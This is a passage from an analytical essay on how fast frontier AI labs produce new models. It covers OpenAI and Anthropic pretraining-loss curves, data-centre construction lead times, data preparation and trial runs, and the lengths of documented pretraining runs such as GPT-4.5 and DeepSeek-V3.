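gw estimates that five to six months separate Spud from the base of GPT-6.2 Astra. The estimate starts from labels on OpenAI's chart, which suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model with the same base, solved a problem that gw calls NS, presumably the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics. Outsiders usually put the largest training runs at three to four months, so a gap of that length would leave enough time for a full run. The public releases of GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra were 208 days apart, a little under seven months.

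To explain the bad years, gw relies on the research firm SemiAnalysis, which had earlier claimed that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining. OpenAI's loss record fits most of that claim. GPT-4o scored 0.904 in May 2024, and GPT-5.2 was still close to GPT-4 nineteen months later. If OpenAI had been successfully training ever larger base models and selling them, its losses would have fallen over time.

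GPT-4.5 is the exception to this claim. OpenAI finished and released it, and its loss was well below that of any earlier OpenAI model. The claim can only be right in the weaker form that OpenAI did not produce a larger base model cheap enough to become the foundation of its main products. The chart also cannot show that any particular run failed, because abandoned runs do not appear on it. The plateau would look the same if OpenAI had chosen to use its compute for reinforcement learning and for cheaper base models of similar quality, such as GPT-4.1.

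The loss data also complicate the story about Spud. If Spud is GPT-5.5, two years of accumulated research brought OpenAI's loss back to about the level GPT-4.5 had reached 14 months earlier, though presumably in a model that cost much less to run. The sharp drop in loss came afterwards, which fits the scaling up in the last part of gw's account better than it fits a single burst of stored-up research.

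OpenAI's next base models should show whether it was catching up or has permanently sped up. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, including the plateau, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year. If OpenAI was mostly clearing a backlog in 2026, the rate should drift back towards that figure. It hasn't yet. The unreleased model's loss is well below GPT-6.2 Astra's, though OpenAI dates both models to the same month.

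### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan answered Pachocki on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve. These are some of its values, as 机器之心 reports them, with the Claude launch dates used earlier.

| Model | Date | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 2024 | 0.279 |
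| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 0.237 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

Fable 5.2's 0.237 and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 are not directly comparable. Each company tested its models on its own code (oaoage, *Anthropic の研究*, 2026), and one codebase may be much more repetitive than the other. The companies also use different units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026). It is safest to compare each company's recent rate of progress with its own earlier rate.

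On that measure, Anthropic had no break like OpenAI's. Its loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, then by 0.013 in the seven months from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, or 0.022 a year. The sharp downward turn that 机器之心 describes in Anthropic's curve in 2026 depends on including internal models. With the November one included, the rate is about 0.043 a year, roughly double the earlier average. Even that overstates the recent improvement, because it compares an unreleased model with older ones dated by their release.

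The difference gives gw some support. If an industry-wide change had made pretraining progress seven times faster, Anthropic should have shown a similar jump. Its rate only doubled, which suggests that most of OpenAI's break came from causes specific to OpenAI, whether a backlog, a sudden increase in scale or the test text.

Anthropic also spent a long stretch releasing models under new names without a better base model. The three Sonnet models from June 2024 to February 2025, including Claude 3.7, have the same loss to three decimal places, so they probably share a base model or differ only slightly in pretraining. Mythos Preview and Fable 5 also have the same loss as each other. Fable 5.1's loss is only 0.002 lower, which could mean that Anthropic pretrained the same base a little more.

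By autumn the pattern had changed. 机器之心 reports that Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 went through the same round of post-training on four successively larger and stronger bases. Anthropic released all four models within 48 days. The four new bases are closer to one effort carried out at four scales, so following the largest model gives a better idea of the pace than counting each base separately.

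A base model may be finished months before the public sees it. The internal August model's loss is within 0.001 of Fable 5.2's. If the two share a base, Anthropic finished pretraining it about three months before the November launch and spent some of that time raising the model's score on its version of the ECI from 175.8 to 179.4.

In early November, before the loss data existed, dprkay (2026) noticed in *dprkay's Shortform* that two unnamed Anthropic models on a METR chart had the same dates as public ones. dprkay thought each pair were different checkpoints of the same pretrained model, because their scores were only 1.6 to 1.7 points apart, or about three weeks of progress. The internal models of August, September and November are further apart, with a gap of 6.0 points between the first two and 4.5 between the last two. Their losses also differ, which post-training cannot explain. They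 are probably two or three separate base models, although checkpoints from one long pretraining run would show similar differences.

### How often a new base model appears

Combining the loss record with the other clues gives this rough sequence for OpenAI.

| Base model first released as | Date | Days since previous row | Main evidence that it was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | – | Much lower loss than GPT-3.5 |
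| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 426 | New tokenizer |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 290 | Lower loss |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 46 | Outside inference from cutoff and price |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 374 | Press accounts, and lower loss than GPT-5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra | 3 September or 17 November 2026 | 133 or 208 | Much lower loss, measured for GPT-6.2 |

The average interval between OpenAI's new base models is eight to nine months, compared with about three months between main versions over the same period. The average could be somewhat shorter, because GPT-5 or GPT-5.3 may have had its own base model, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra may each have had one too. It could be longer if GPT-4.1 was a reworked version of an older base. In 2026 the interval shortened to between four and seven months, and OpenAI had another base model by November.

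Anthropic's intervals are harder to determine. Among its larger models, the loss reached new lows in March 2024 and June 2024, then stayed level through February 2025. Seven months passed between the launches of Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, and Opus 5.5 also launched in that period with its own base. Inside the company, the loss reached new lows in August, September and November, which suggests a new or substantially further trained base every one to two months.

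This pace is more plausible than it sounds because the runs are smaller than many people assumed. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often much less. A cluster of 100,000 of the chips in the earlier worked example would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. The company can also choose to go slower. At the end of November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks.

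There is no such record for Google. Mowshowitz has called on it to publish its losses, even if they can't be compared with another company's, because the change from one Gemini to the next would be informative. Without them, the yearly whole-number versions are only weak evidence that Google pretrains a new base model each year, since OpenAI reached GPT-5 with little improvement in its base. Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon and Neon came out within seven weeks of one another, and they could be three sizes pretrained separately, several products of one base, or a mixture. Knowledge cutoffs and prices could narrow the possibilities, as they did for OpenAI, but AI Futures Project's error about GPT-5 shows that such clues can badly mislead outsiders.

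## How long does it take to build the computing cluster?

Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, and building one of the largest new sites takes about two years. Little of this time adds to the gaps between releases, because a developer can train its current models on existing clusters while the next cluster is being built. Construction mainly limits how large each new generation can be.

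### From the decision to the first training job

A company needs money to start building, but not the full amount. According to ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* (2026), the cloud company Oracle finished financing its data centres for OpenAI only in November 2026, when one of them was nearly complete. A lack of money doesn't seem to be delaying the leading developers yet. An August 2026 case study of Anthropic, summarised in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. But Epoch AI expected the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

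Getting power can take longer than any other part of building the site. Large US power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, according to Epoch AI. A company can avoid some of that wait by reviving an old plant, such as Three Mile Island, but energy delays can still occur after construction starts. In September, such delays at a New Mexico data center, one of OpenAI's largest projects, led Oracle to invoke a contract clause covering events outside a party's control (Wheatley, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*, 2026).

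Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the build time for a gigawatt-scale data centre at 2.1 years. A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI estimates construction dates from satellite images, permits and company statements. Once the roof is finished, it assumes another 150 days to fit out the interior, install the racks of chips and connect the network, or longer if the cooling or power isn't ready.

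A developer can order chips while the building goes up, so the delivery time need not add to the total. Large orders generally take tens of weeks. Meta, for example, waited six months for 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Shortages can lengthen the wait. Epoch AI's Venkat Somala found that advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, limited production in late 2024, and that memory supply limited it through 2025.

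Installation has become faster. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported about three months between delivery and first revenue in May 2025, and only weeks by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Debugging is harder to time, because it overlaps with installation. *Are we dismissing AI spend before the 6x lands?*, a blog post by Alderson, describes reports that overheating and leaks delayed Nvidia's GB200 systems, which need liquid cooling. These reports are weak evidence of how long any delay lasted, but a new type of chip probably takes longer to get working than a familiar one.

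### Why larger clusters take longer

Edelman and Ho estimated these lead times for Epoch AI in September 2025.

| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
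| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

They concluded that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. The middle of the range is about $170 million for buying chips and about $17 billion for a very large data centre. That hundredfold increase is two tenfold steps, and the lead time rises by two years.

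Edelman and Ho expected this to slow the growth of compute. They estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute and that this was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but they thought longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. The extra construction time accounts for only about two of those five years, since going from $15 billion to a trillion takes fewer than two tenfold steps. The rest presumably comes from repeatedly waiting for investment, because Edelman and Ho assume that investors see what one expansion earns before paying for the next.

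They point out that this assumption could be wrong. Better benchmarks or forecasts might convince investors before a cluster has earned anything, and then companies could order several expansions at once. Lead times could also shrink if companies apply for permits before they have funding, if a government backs the work, or if robots and AI speed up construction. They are also unsure of the size of the effect and say it could plausibly be half as large. But they describe this as four months per tenfold increase instead of eight, and their main estimate is a year, not eight months.

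The rule applies to a company's total compute, and a single training run uses only part of that. Edelman and Ho thought developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their compute.

### Colossus, Abilene and Hyperion

The best-known exception to the table is Colossus, the cluster that Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, built in Memphis in 122 days. The investment firm BOND dates the cluster's first job across all four halls to 30 August 2024, which puts the start of construction at the end of April. Lockwood, who keeps reference notes on supercomputers, cites Nvidia's figure of 19 days between the first rack's arrival and the start of training.

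xAI could move this fast partly because it converted a vacant Electrolux factory rather than constructing a new building (Data Center Frontier, *xAI's AI Factories*). The 122 days exclude whatever time xAI spent choosing the site and ordering chips. xAI says it then doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips in another 92 days, or by the end of November. Epoch AI dates that size to February 2025, though its dates for the largest sites can be off by three months.

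The other sites are larger. Megawatts here measure IT power, which is the power available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Site | Work began | First chips running | Size in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | April 2024 | August 2024 | About 300,000 H100-equivalents |
| Colossus 2 | By February 2025 | October 2025 | 946 MW, 1.5 million H100-equivalents |
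| Abilene (OpenAI) | 2024 | September 2025 | 824 MW, about 1 million H100-equivalents |
| Hyperion (Meta) | By December 2024 | Not yet | Projected for 2028: 1,632 MW, 3.7 million H100-equivalents |

xAI also built the first part of Colossus 2 quickly. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that the site reached 200 MW in six months, compared with about 15 months for similar projects by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI. Growing to about a gigawatt took much longer than the three additional months the article suggested were possible. Epoch AI put the site at 239 MW in January 2026 and at 946 MW in June, more than 15 months after Epoch's timeline for the site begins.

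The Abilene campus in Texas has roughly kept to its schedule. Its developer, Crusoe, planned to reach 1.2 GW in 2026, two years after starting construction. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates 824 MW of IT power, or between 1.0 and 1.2 GW with Epoch's usual allowance for cooling. DoNews' *Oracle完成OpenAI合作所需租金筹集，Abilene园区已投入GPT-6训练*, a machine-written brief on an Oracle announcement, reports that Abilene was nearly complete on 20 November and that OpenAI had already used it to train GPT-6 Astra. That model came out on 3 September, so if the brief is right, OpenAI trained it on the finished parts of the campus while contractors worked on the rest.

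The expected date for Hyperion has moved earlier, whereas such dates usually slip. In 2025, Edelman and Ho expected it in late 2029 or 2030, a lead time of four to five years. Epoch AI now expects it by January 2028, about three years after its timeline begins. However, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* had earlier forecast 5 million H100-equivalents for the completed site, so the new date could be earlier partly because it counts a smaller project. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin has slipped from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028.

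### Has the growth of compute slowed down?

There is little sign of a slowdown so far. Company spending has grown faster than Edelman and Ho's figure of 2.2-fold a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth at threefold a year for OpenAI and fourfold for Anthropic. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion, up from $433 million for the whole of 2023.

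OpenAI's physical capacity grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Because its chips also became more efficient, its computing power grew about 17-fold in those two years. The company has since leased a 10 GW campus, as Deutscher reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026), but much work remains before a site that size becomes a working cluster.

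Growth in chip sales did slow, but most of the slowdown came before Edelman and Ho wrote their essay, too early to support the prediction. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips. Epoch AI's older figure of 3.3-fold a year is not directly comparable, because it covers total available capacity since 2022, including the 2023 surge.

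The largest single sites are also on trend. From 2019 to 2025, the performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and 26 months later Colossus 2 has 15 times as many, slightly more than the seven-month trend predicts. In June, Epoch AI forecast that no site would be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and that growth would return to trend around the end of that year.

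This only partly tests the prediction. Companies started many of the sites that opened in 2026 one or two years earlier, so any hesitation by investors now would show up around 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been able to grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips. They had an estimated 15–20% of operating compute at the end of 2025. If two companies with a combined 20% share kept growing fourfold a year while the world's supply grew threefold, they would use about 80% of it within five years. After that, they could grow little faster than the supply of chips and power, and the longest lead times in Edelman and Ho's table would matter much more.

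### Why slow construction doesn't mean slow releases

Construction projects can overlap, just as development cycles do. A developer that starts a two-year project every year gets new capacity once a year, and it can train models on its older clusters in between. OpenAI's releases have been even less tied to any one site. The company released twelve main GPT versions, on roughly four new base models, while contractors were building the Abilene site in 2025 and 2026.

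Epoch AI found that the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years for chip designs from Nvidia's V100 onward. The sample was only five designs, but on that timescale a cluster can serve several generations of models.

A new cluster matters more for the size of a training run, because more chips can do more computation in the same time. The largest sites already have far more capacity than many new models need. At 40% utilisation, a million H100-equivalents would perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days if a developer could devote all of them to one run. Most of the 2026 Claude models took less compute than that to train.

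Developers divide their compute among several uses. In 2025 OpenAI split its capacity about evenly between research and serving customers, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. To do a larger training run before its next site opens, it can take chips from other work.

Construction sets the release date when a company plans a model that is too big for any cluster it can use. xAI, for example, first tried to arrange computing power for Grok 3 through Oracle, then decided to build its own cluster, Colossus, and couldn't train the model as planned until the cluster was ready. A company in this position gains a lot from finishing in four months instead of two years. OpenAI and Anthropic already have several large sites, so a delay at one is more likely to make their next model smaller than to prevent its release.

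### New chips bring large jumps

Clusters grow unevenly partly because chips improve in generations. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, when most spending went to Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell.

Buyers switched to Blackwell quickly. In the third quarter of 2024, they spent $23 billion on the H100 and H200 and nothing on Blackwell systems. Two quarters later, they spent more than twice as much on Blackwell as on the older chips, and by the end of 2025 sales of the older chips had fallen almost to zero. Companies that had waited years for buildings and power could therefore fill them with much better hardware within a few quarters.

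Better chips are especially valuable when power is scarce. Colossus 1 had about 720 H100-equivalents per megawatt when it opened, and Colossus 2 now has about 1,600. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) projects 5.1 million H100-equivalents at that site by the end of 2028, or about 2,900 per megawatt, if Oracle and its developer resolve the energy delays. Because each megawatt supports more computing than before, the record for a site's computing capacity doubles every seven months, while the record for a site's power doubles every ten.

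A new chip generation leads to better public models only after a long delay. Nvidia's Blackwell systems first appeared in sales figures in late 2024, and by the end of 2025 they made up most of OpenAI's computing power. Given that timing, larger training runs on Blackwell are one plausible cause of the steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss between April and November 2026.

Nvidia has begun shipping its next generation of chips, Rubin, but had recorded no sales of them by the end of July 2026. If Rubin follows Blackwell's timetable, its largest effect on new base models will come in 2028. Other suppliers' chips could fill some of the gap before then. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The newer chips were more powerful, so the total computing power shipped doubled.

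## How much time goes into data and trial runs before training starts?

Preparation took about a year for the two large models with published figures. OpenAI's team worked on GPT-4.5 for roughly a year before starting the main run. Dozens of contributors spent a year on the software, tokenizer and text for BLOOM, an open model built to match GPT-3, according to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). BLOOM's training run took only three and a half months, according to Foreman's *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (2026).

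A small team with a proven recipe needs far less time. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, spent two to three weeks on trial runs for pretraining SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights. The pretraining itself then took 30 days.

Most developers that publish a training time leave out the preparation. For example, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of their 32-billion-weight model. They had already worked out the recipe on models of 7 billion weights or fewer, but they don't say how long that took.

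### From web pages to a dataset

Meta described its data work step by step in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It first collected text written up to the end of 2023 and dropped websites with adult content or a lot of personal information.

Meta next extracted the text of each web page from the surrounding code, menus and cookie notices. It built its own program for this, with special handling for mathematics and programming code, and had people compare the results with those of existing tools.

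Meta then removed duplicates. It kept only the latest version of the page at each web address, deleted near-identical documents across the whole dataset, and deleted any line that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. Staff who checked by hand found that the last rule also removed a lot of good text, but Meta kept it because its tests showed strong improvements.

Staff then filtered the data. Simple rules removed error logs, pages with many obscene words and documents full of unusual tokens. To judge quality, staff wrote a description of what they wanted and had Llama 2, the previous model, check a sample of documents against it. They used the results to train a much smaller model that could score documents quickly.

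Finally, Meta chose the data mix by training several small models on each candidate and then testing the most promising mix on a larger model. About half of the final mix was general knowledge, a quarter was mathematics and reasoning, 17% was code and 8% was non-English text.

Meta used a test that needed less compute to assess single datasets. It took a half-trained 8-billion-parameter model and finished training it on 40 billion tokens, 30% of them from the dataset being tested. That is about 2×10²¹ FLOP, which 1,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation could do in under an hour and a half.

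The Olmo 3 team followed much the same steps in 2025. It cleaned a pool of 9 trillion tokens, selected a mix of about 6 trillion, and added a large collection of academic PDFs converted to plain text. It also prepared a separate 100-billion-token mix for midtraining that included math and code problems, instructions, and examples of step-by-step reasoning.

Developers now also use synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for another to learn from. The Olmo 3 team, for example, used synthetic examples with long chains of reasoning in post-training. Producing this text takes computing time, and a developer first needs a model good enough to write it.

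### Machine time and people's time

Before training, software has to convert the cleaned text into tokens, and the slow part is reading and writing the files. Foreman, who trains models on supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory, calls data preparation "the first wall". If a team changes its tokenizer, it has to convert everything again, and Foreman warns that redoing 2 trillion tokens can use up a project's whole allocation of computer time.

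Better software can greatly reduce the computing time for data preparation. Building an index of 2 trillion tokens took about an hour with one process and two minutes with many.

Human work is harder to speed up. People have to write the filter rules, read what they remove and decide whether the result is better. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes an open 65-billion-weight model whose developers chose among existing filter rules by reviewing samples of the text. None of these teams reports how many hours each step took, but human judgement and waiting for trial results probably take more calendar time than running the filters.

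Much of this work carries over to the next model. A team can reuse tokenized text as long as it keeps the same tokenizer, and Olmo 3 kept Olmo 2's tokenizer and most of its design. A developer that releases several base models a year is therefore unlikely to spend a full year preparing each one.

### Trial runs

Hugging Face's standard trial run for SmolLM3 trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took about a day and a half on eight H100s. The team tested one change at a time and added each change that helped to the baseline for the next test.

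Extra chips help only up to a point with this method. A team can test twenty ideas at once, but it can't test an idea against an improved baseline until an earlier round has found the improvement. The rounds therefore have to run one after another, so ten rounds of a day and a half each take 15 days however many chips the team has.

| SmolLM3 work | Chips | Days | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials for pretraining | 192 | 15 | 69,120 |
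| Trials for midtraining | 192 | 10 | 46,080 |
| Main pretraining run | 384 | 30 | 276,480 |
| Restart and debugging | 192–384 | 7 | 46,080 |

(Elsewhere Hugging Face gives 20 days for the pretraining trials, but 15 days matches its chip-hour figure.) The team ran more than 100 trials, some during the main run, and planned the whole project for roughly three months.

Small trials don't catch every problem. Hugging Face was a trillion tokens into an 11-trillion-token run when a problem that had not appeared at small scale forced it to start again. Foreman's team tried three optimizers, the rules that turn errors into weight adjustments, on an 80-billion-weight model, and all three broke down within 14 steps. One of those attempts used about 6,100 node-hours, where a node is one of the supercomputer's many linked machines. Developers of very large models therefore also need some very large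 trials, which take longer.

### How OpenAI prepared GPT-4.5

OpenAI team members discussed the making of GPT-4.5 in an April 2025 video. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-generated summary with quotations, they said that the project had begun about two years earlier and that work had started about a year before the training run. The two statements are consistent if the run began around May 2024, which is also Epoch AI's estimate.

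| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Around spring 2023 | OpenAI starts the project |
| August to November 2023 | Model designers and systems engineers begin working closely together |
| Around May 2024 | Main training run begins |
| Around September 2024 | Main training run ends |
| 27 February 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-4.5 |

During the year of preparation, the team did "a number of very large de-risking runs", according to a member quoted in Lockwood's *GPT-4.5*. It also checked that each improvement still helped as models got larger. The engineers had to change their training software to spread the run over several clusters, because no single cluster was big enough. The project took hundreds of people and, by the team's account, almost all of OpenAI's effort.

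OpenAI started the run with many issues unresolved. The team said it almost always does this, because fixing them all first would cause too much delay. Hardware failed often early in the run, as it tends to with a new generation of chips. Based on the status tracker, training would at one point have taken two years, but the estimate fell as engineers fixed problems.

One fault was in PyTorch, an open-source library used by many AI developers. OpenAI ran most operations with its own code but fell back on PyTorch for minor ones, including a simple sum. On a rarely used code path, that sum crashed the run once every hundred or thousand steps, so a short trial could easily miss the bug. When the team voted on the likely cause of its problems, this bug got the fewest votes. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* describes a long effort to isolate it, and the fix also resolved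 several problems that had seemed unrelated.

It's unclear how much the year of preparation delayed GPT-4.5. The team knew from the start that a big new cluster was coming, so it may have done some of the work while it would have been waiting for chips anyway. OpenAI also kept releasing other models, including GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than any earlier OpenAI model, but *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) reported that its capabilities already lagged behind competitors' when it came out.

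Training a model is much easier the second time. According to Weights & Biases, OpenAI could retrain GPT-4 with far fewer people using the systems it built for GPT-4.5.

### How much computing goes into experiments?

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that, or 9.6%, paid for the final training runs of released models, and most of the $500 million probably went to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's final training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of $400 million to $500 million.

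Preparation didn't necessarily take nine times as long as training, because many experiments run at the same time and the other 90% also covers basic research, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. The estimate is rough because it relies on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, gave firmer spending figures when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 22.6% of research computing at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The researchers had expected followers to need fewer experiments than OpenAI, because a follower can copy what already works. MiniMax's figure fits that expectation, but Z.ai's hardly does. Even MiniMax's figure depends heavily on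 a guess about its video model, Hailuo. Leaving out Hailuo's training cost lowers the share to 12.2%, which is somewhat too low because the spending total still includes research on Hailuo.

All of these shares measure spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, as jobs fail or researchers work out what to try next, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

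SmolLM3's main run took 63% of its chip-hours, a far larger share than at any of the three companies. Hugging Face counted the trials for a single model, while the companies' totals include research that may not produce useful results for years, if ever. Hugging Face also already had a working recipe from SmolLM2.

OpenAI's spending on research computing has grown since 2024. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for 2025, but that total doesn't separate experiments from final runs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes in one version of its forecast that training always takes a tenth of the total. That share is a reasonable placeholder, but it comes from one company in one year.

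### Is better data worth the wait?

Patel and Han measured a 12-fold gain from data in small models, against 3.7-fold from model recipes, which suggests that data work is well worth doing. Their oldest recipe was GPT-2's and their newest was OLMo 2's. The datasets ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, to far larger collections such as Ultra-FineWeb, which used much more sophisticated filtering.

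The gains from the recipe and the gains from the data were mostly independent. Adding the two effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. A developer can therefore have separate teams improve the data and the model at the same time.

However, a single H100 at 40% utilisation could finish the largest of these runs in about seven hours. Meta used 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, nearly four million times as much as that run.

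Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less in large models. A small model has little capacity, so poor text crowds out good text, while a large one may have room for both. Very strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer has to train on the same documents many times, which works less well than using a bigger, rougher dataset. They also think their test undervalues model research, because many advances in that research made large training runs possible without making small ones more efficient.

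Even taken at face value, the result is a weak reason to postpone a run. A 12-fold gain in six years averages about 3.5% a month, so delaying a three-month run by a month would save about three days of training. A team that has just found a serious flaw in its data might gain much more, but it usually makes sense to start and leave the improvements for later.

Staff can keep preparing data for the last part of a training run after the first part has started. Foreman's team changed the data mix twice while training a 2-billion-parameter model on 7.77 trillion tokens, and the loss dropped each time.

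### What a knowledge cutoff reveals

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date of the latest events its training data covers. Outsiders can use it to estimate roughly how long before release the developer stopped collecting data.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | End of 2023 | 23 July 2024 | 7 months |
| GPT-4.5 | October 2023 | 27 February 2025 | 16 months |
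| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 months |

The gap between a model's data cutoff and its release includes the last part of the data work, training, post-training and testing. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* gives the cutoff for GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI's dates make it possible to separate the stages that followed. Training started about seven months after the cutoff and took about four months. The release came five months after training ended.

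OpenAI could have added recent text many months after finishing GPT-6 Astra's main dataset, so the model's much shorter gap may not mean that OpenAI prepared its data faster. A few billion new tokens, a tiny fraction of the trillions in the main dataset, would be enough to teach a model about recent events.

Point releases can distort the gap in the other direction. If a developer keeps building on an old base model without refreshing its data, each new version has the same cutoff but a later release date, so the gap grows even though nobody has prepared new data.

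## How long does a pretraining run last, and why not longer?

Most documented pretraining runs for large language models lasted between one and four months. A longer run on the same chips would produce a stronger model, but to finish by the same date the developer would have to start earlier, with older chips and older methods. Epoch AI estimates that this makes runs longer than about nine months a poor choice. The largest runs of 2026 appear to last less than half that time.

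### The documented runs

| Model | Released | Chips | Days | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 2022 | 384 A100 | about 105 | 5×10²³* |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 25,000 A100 | 90–100 | 3×10²⁵* |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | up to 16,384 H100 | about 78 | 3.8×10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 2,048 H800 | 54 | 3.3×10²⁴ |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 40,000–100,000 H100 | 90–165 | 1–6×10²⁶* |
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | 384 H100 | 30 | 2×10²³ |
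| Trinity Large | 2026 | 2,048 B300 | 33 | 1.3×10²⁴ |

The asterisks mark rough calculations that assume 40% utilisation and count an A100 as a third of an H100. The figures for OpenAI's two models are the least certain. GPT-4's chip count and run length come from leaked data that SemiAnalysis examined, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and GPT-4.5's are Epoch AI's estimates. Trinity Large is an open model from the San Francisco company Arcee AI, whose chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, told VentureBeat how long its training run lasted.

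The length of a pretraining run is a poor indicator of how much compute it uses. GPT-4.5 used at least 500 times as much compute as SmolLM3, but its run was only three to six times as long. The rest of the difference came from OpenAI having far more chips. BLOOM trained for longer than Llama 3.1 but used about an eightieth of the compute.

Some of the longest runs are therefore at small projects with few chips. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of open models. The 2-billion-weight model took 36 days to train and the 7-billion-weight model took 49 days. The team expected the 40-billion-weight model to take about 215 days. These figures count only effective training time. The team started on a new cluster with faulty chips, and once the cluster opened to other users, it had to queue for machines after each interruption.

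DeepSeek-V3 is the easiest run to check, because its developer published the chip-hours. Pretraining took 2.664 million of them on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips:

2,664,000 chip-hours ÷ 2,048 chips = 1,301 hours ≈ 54 days

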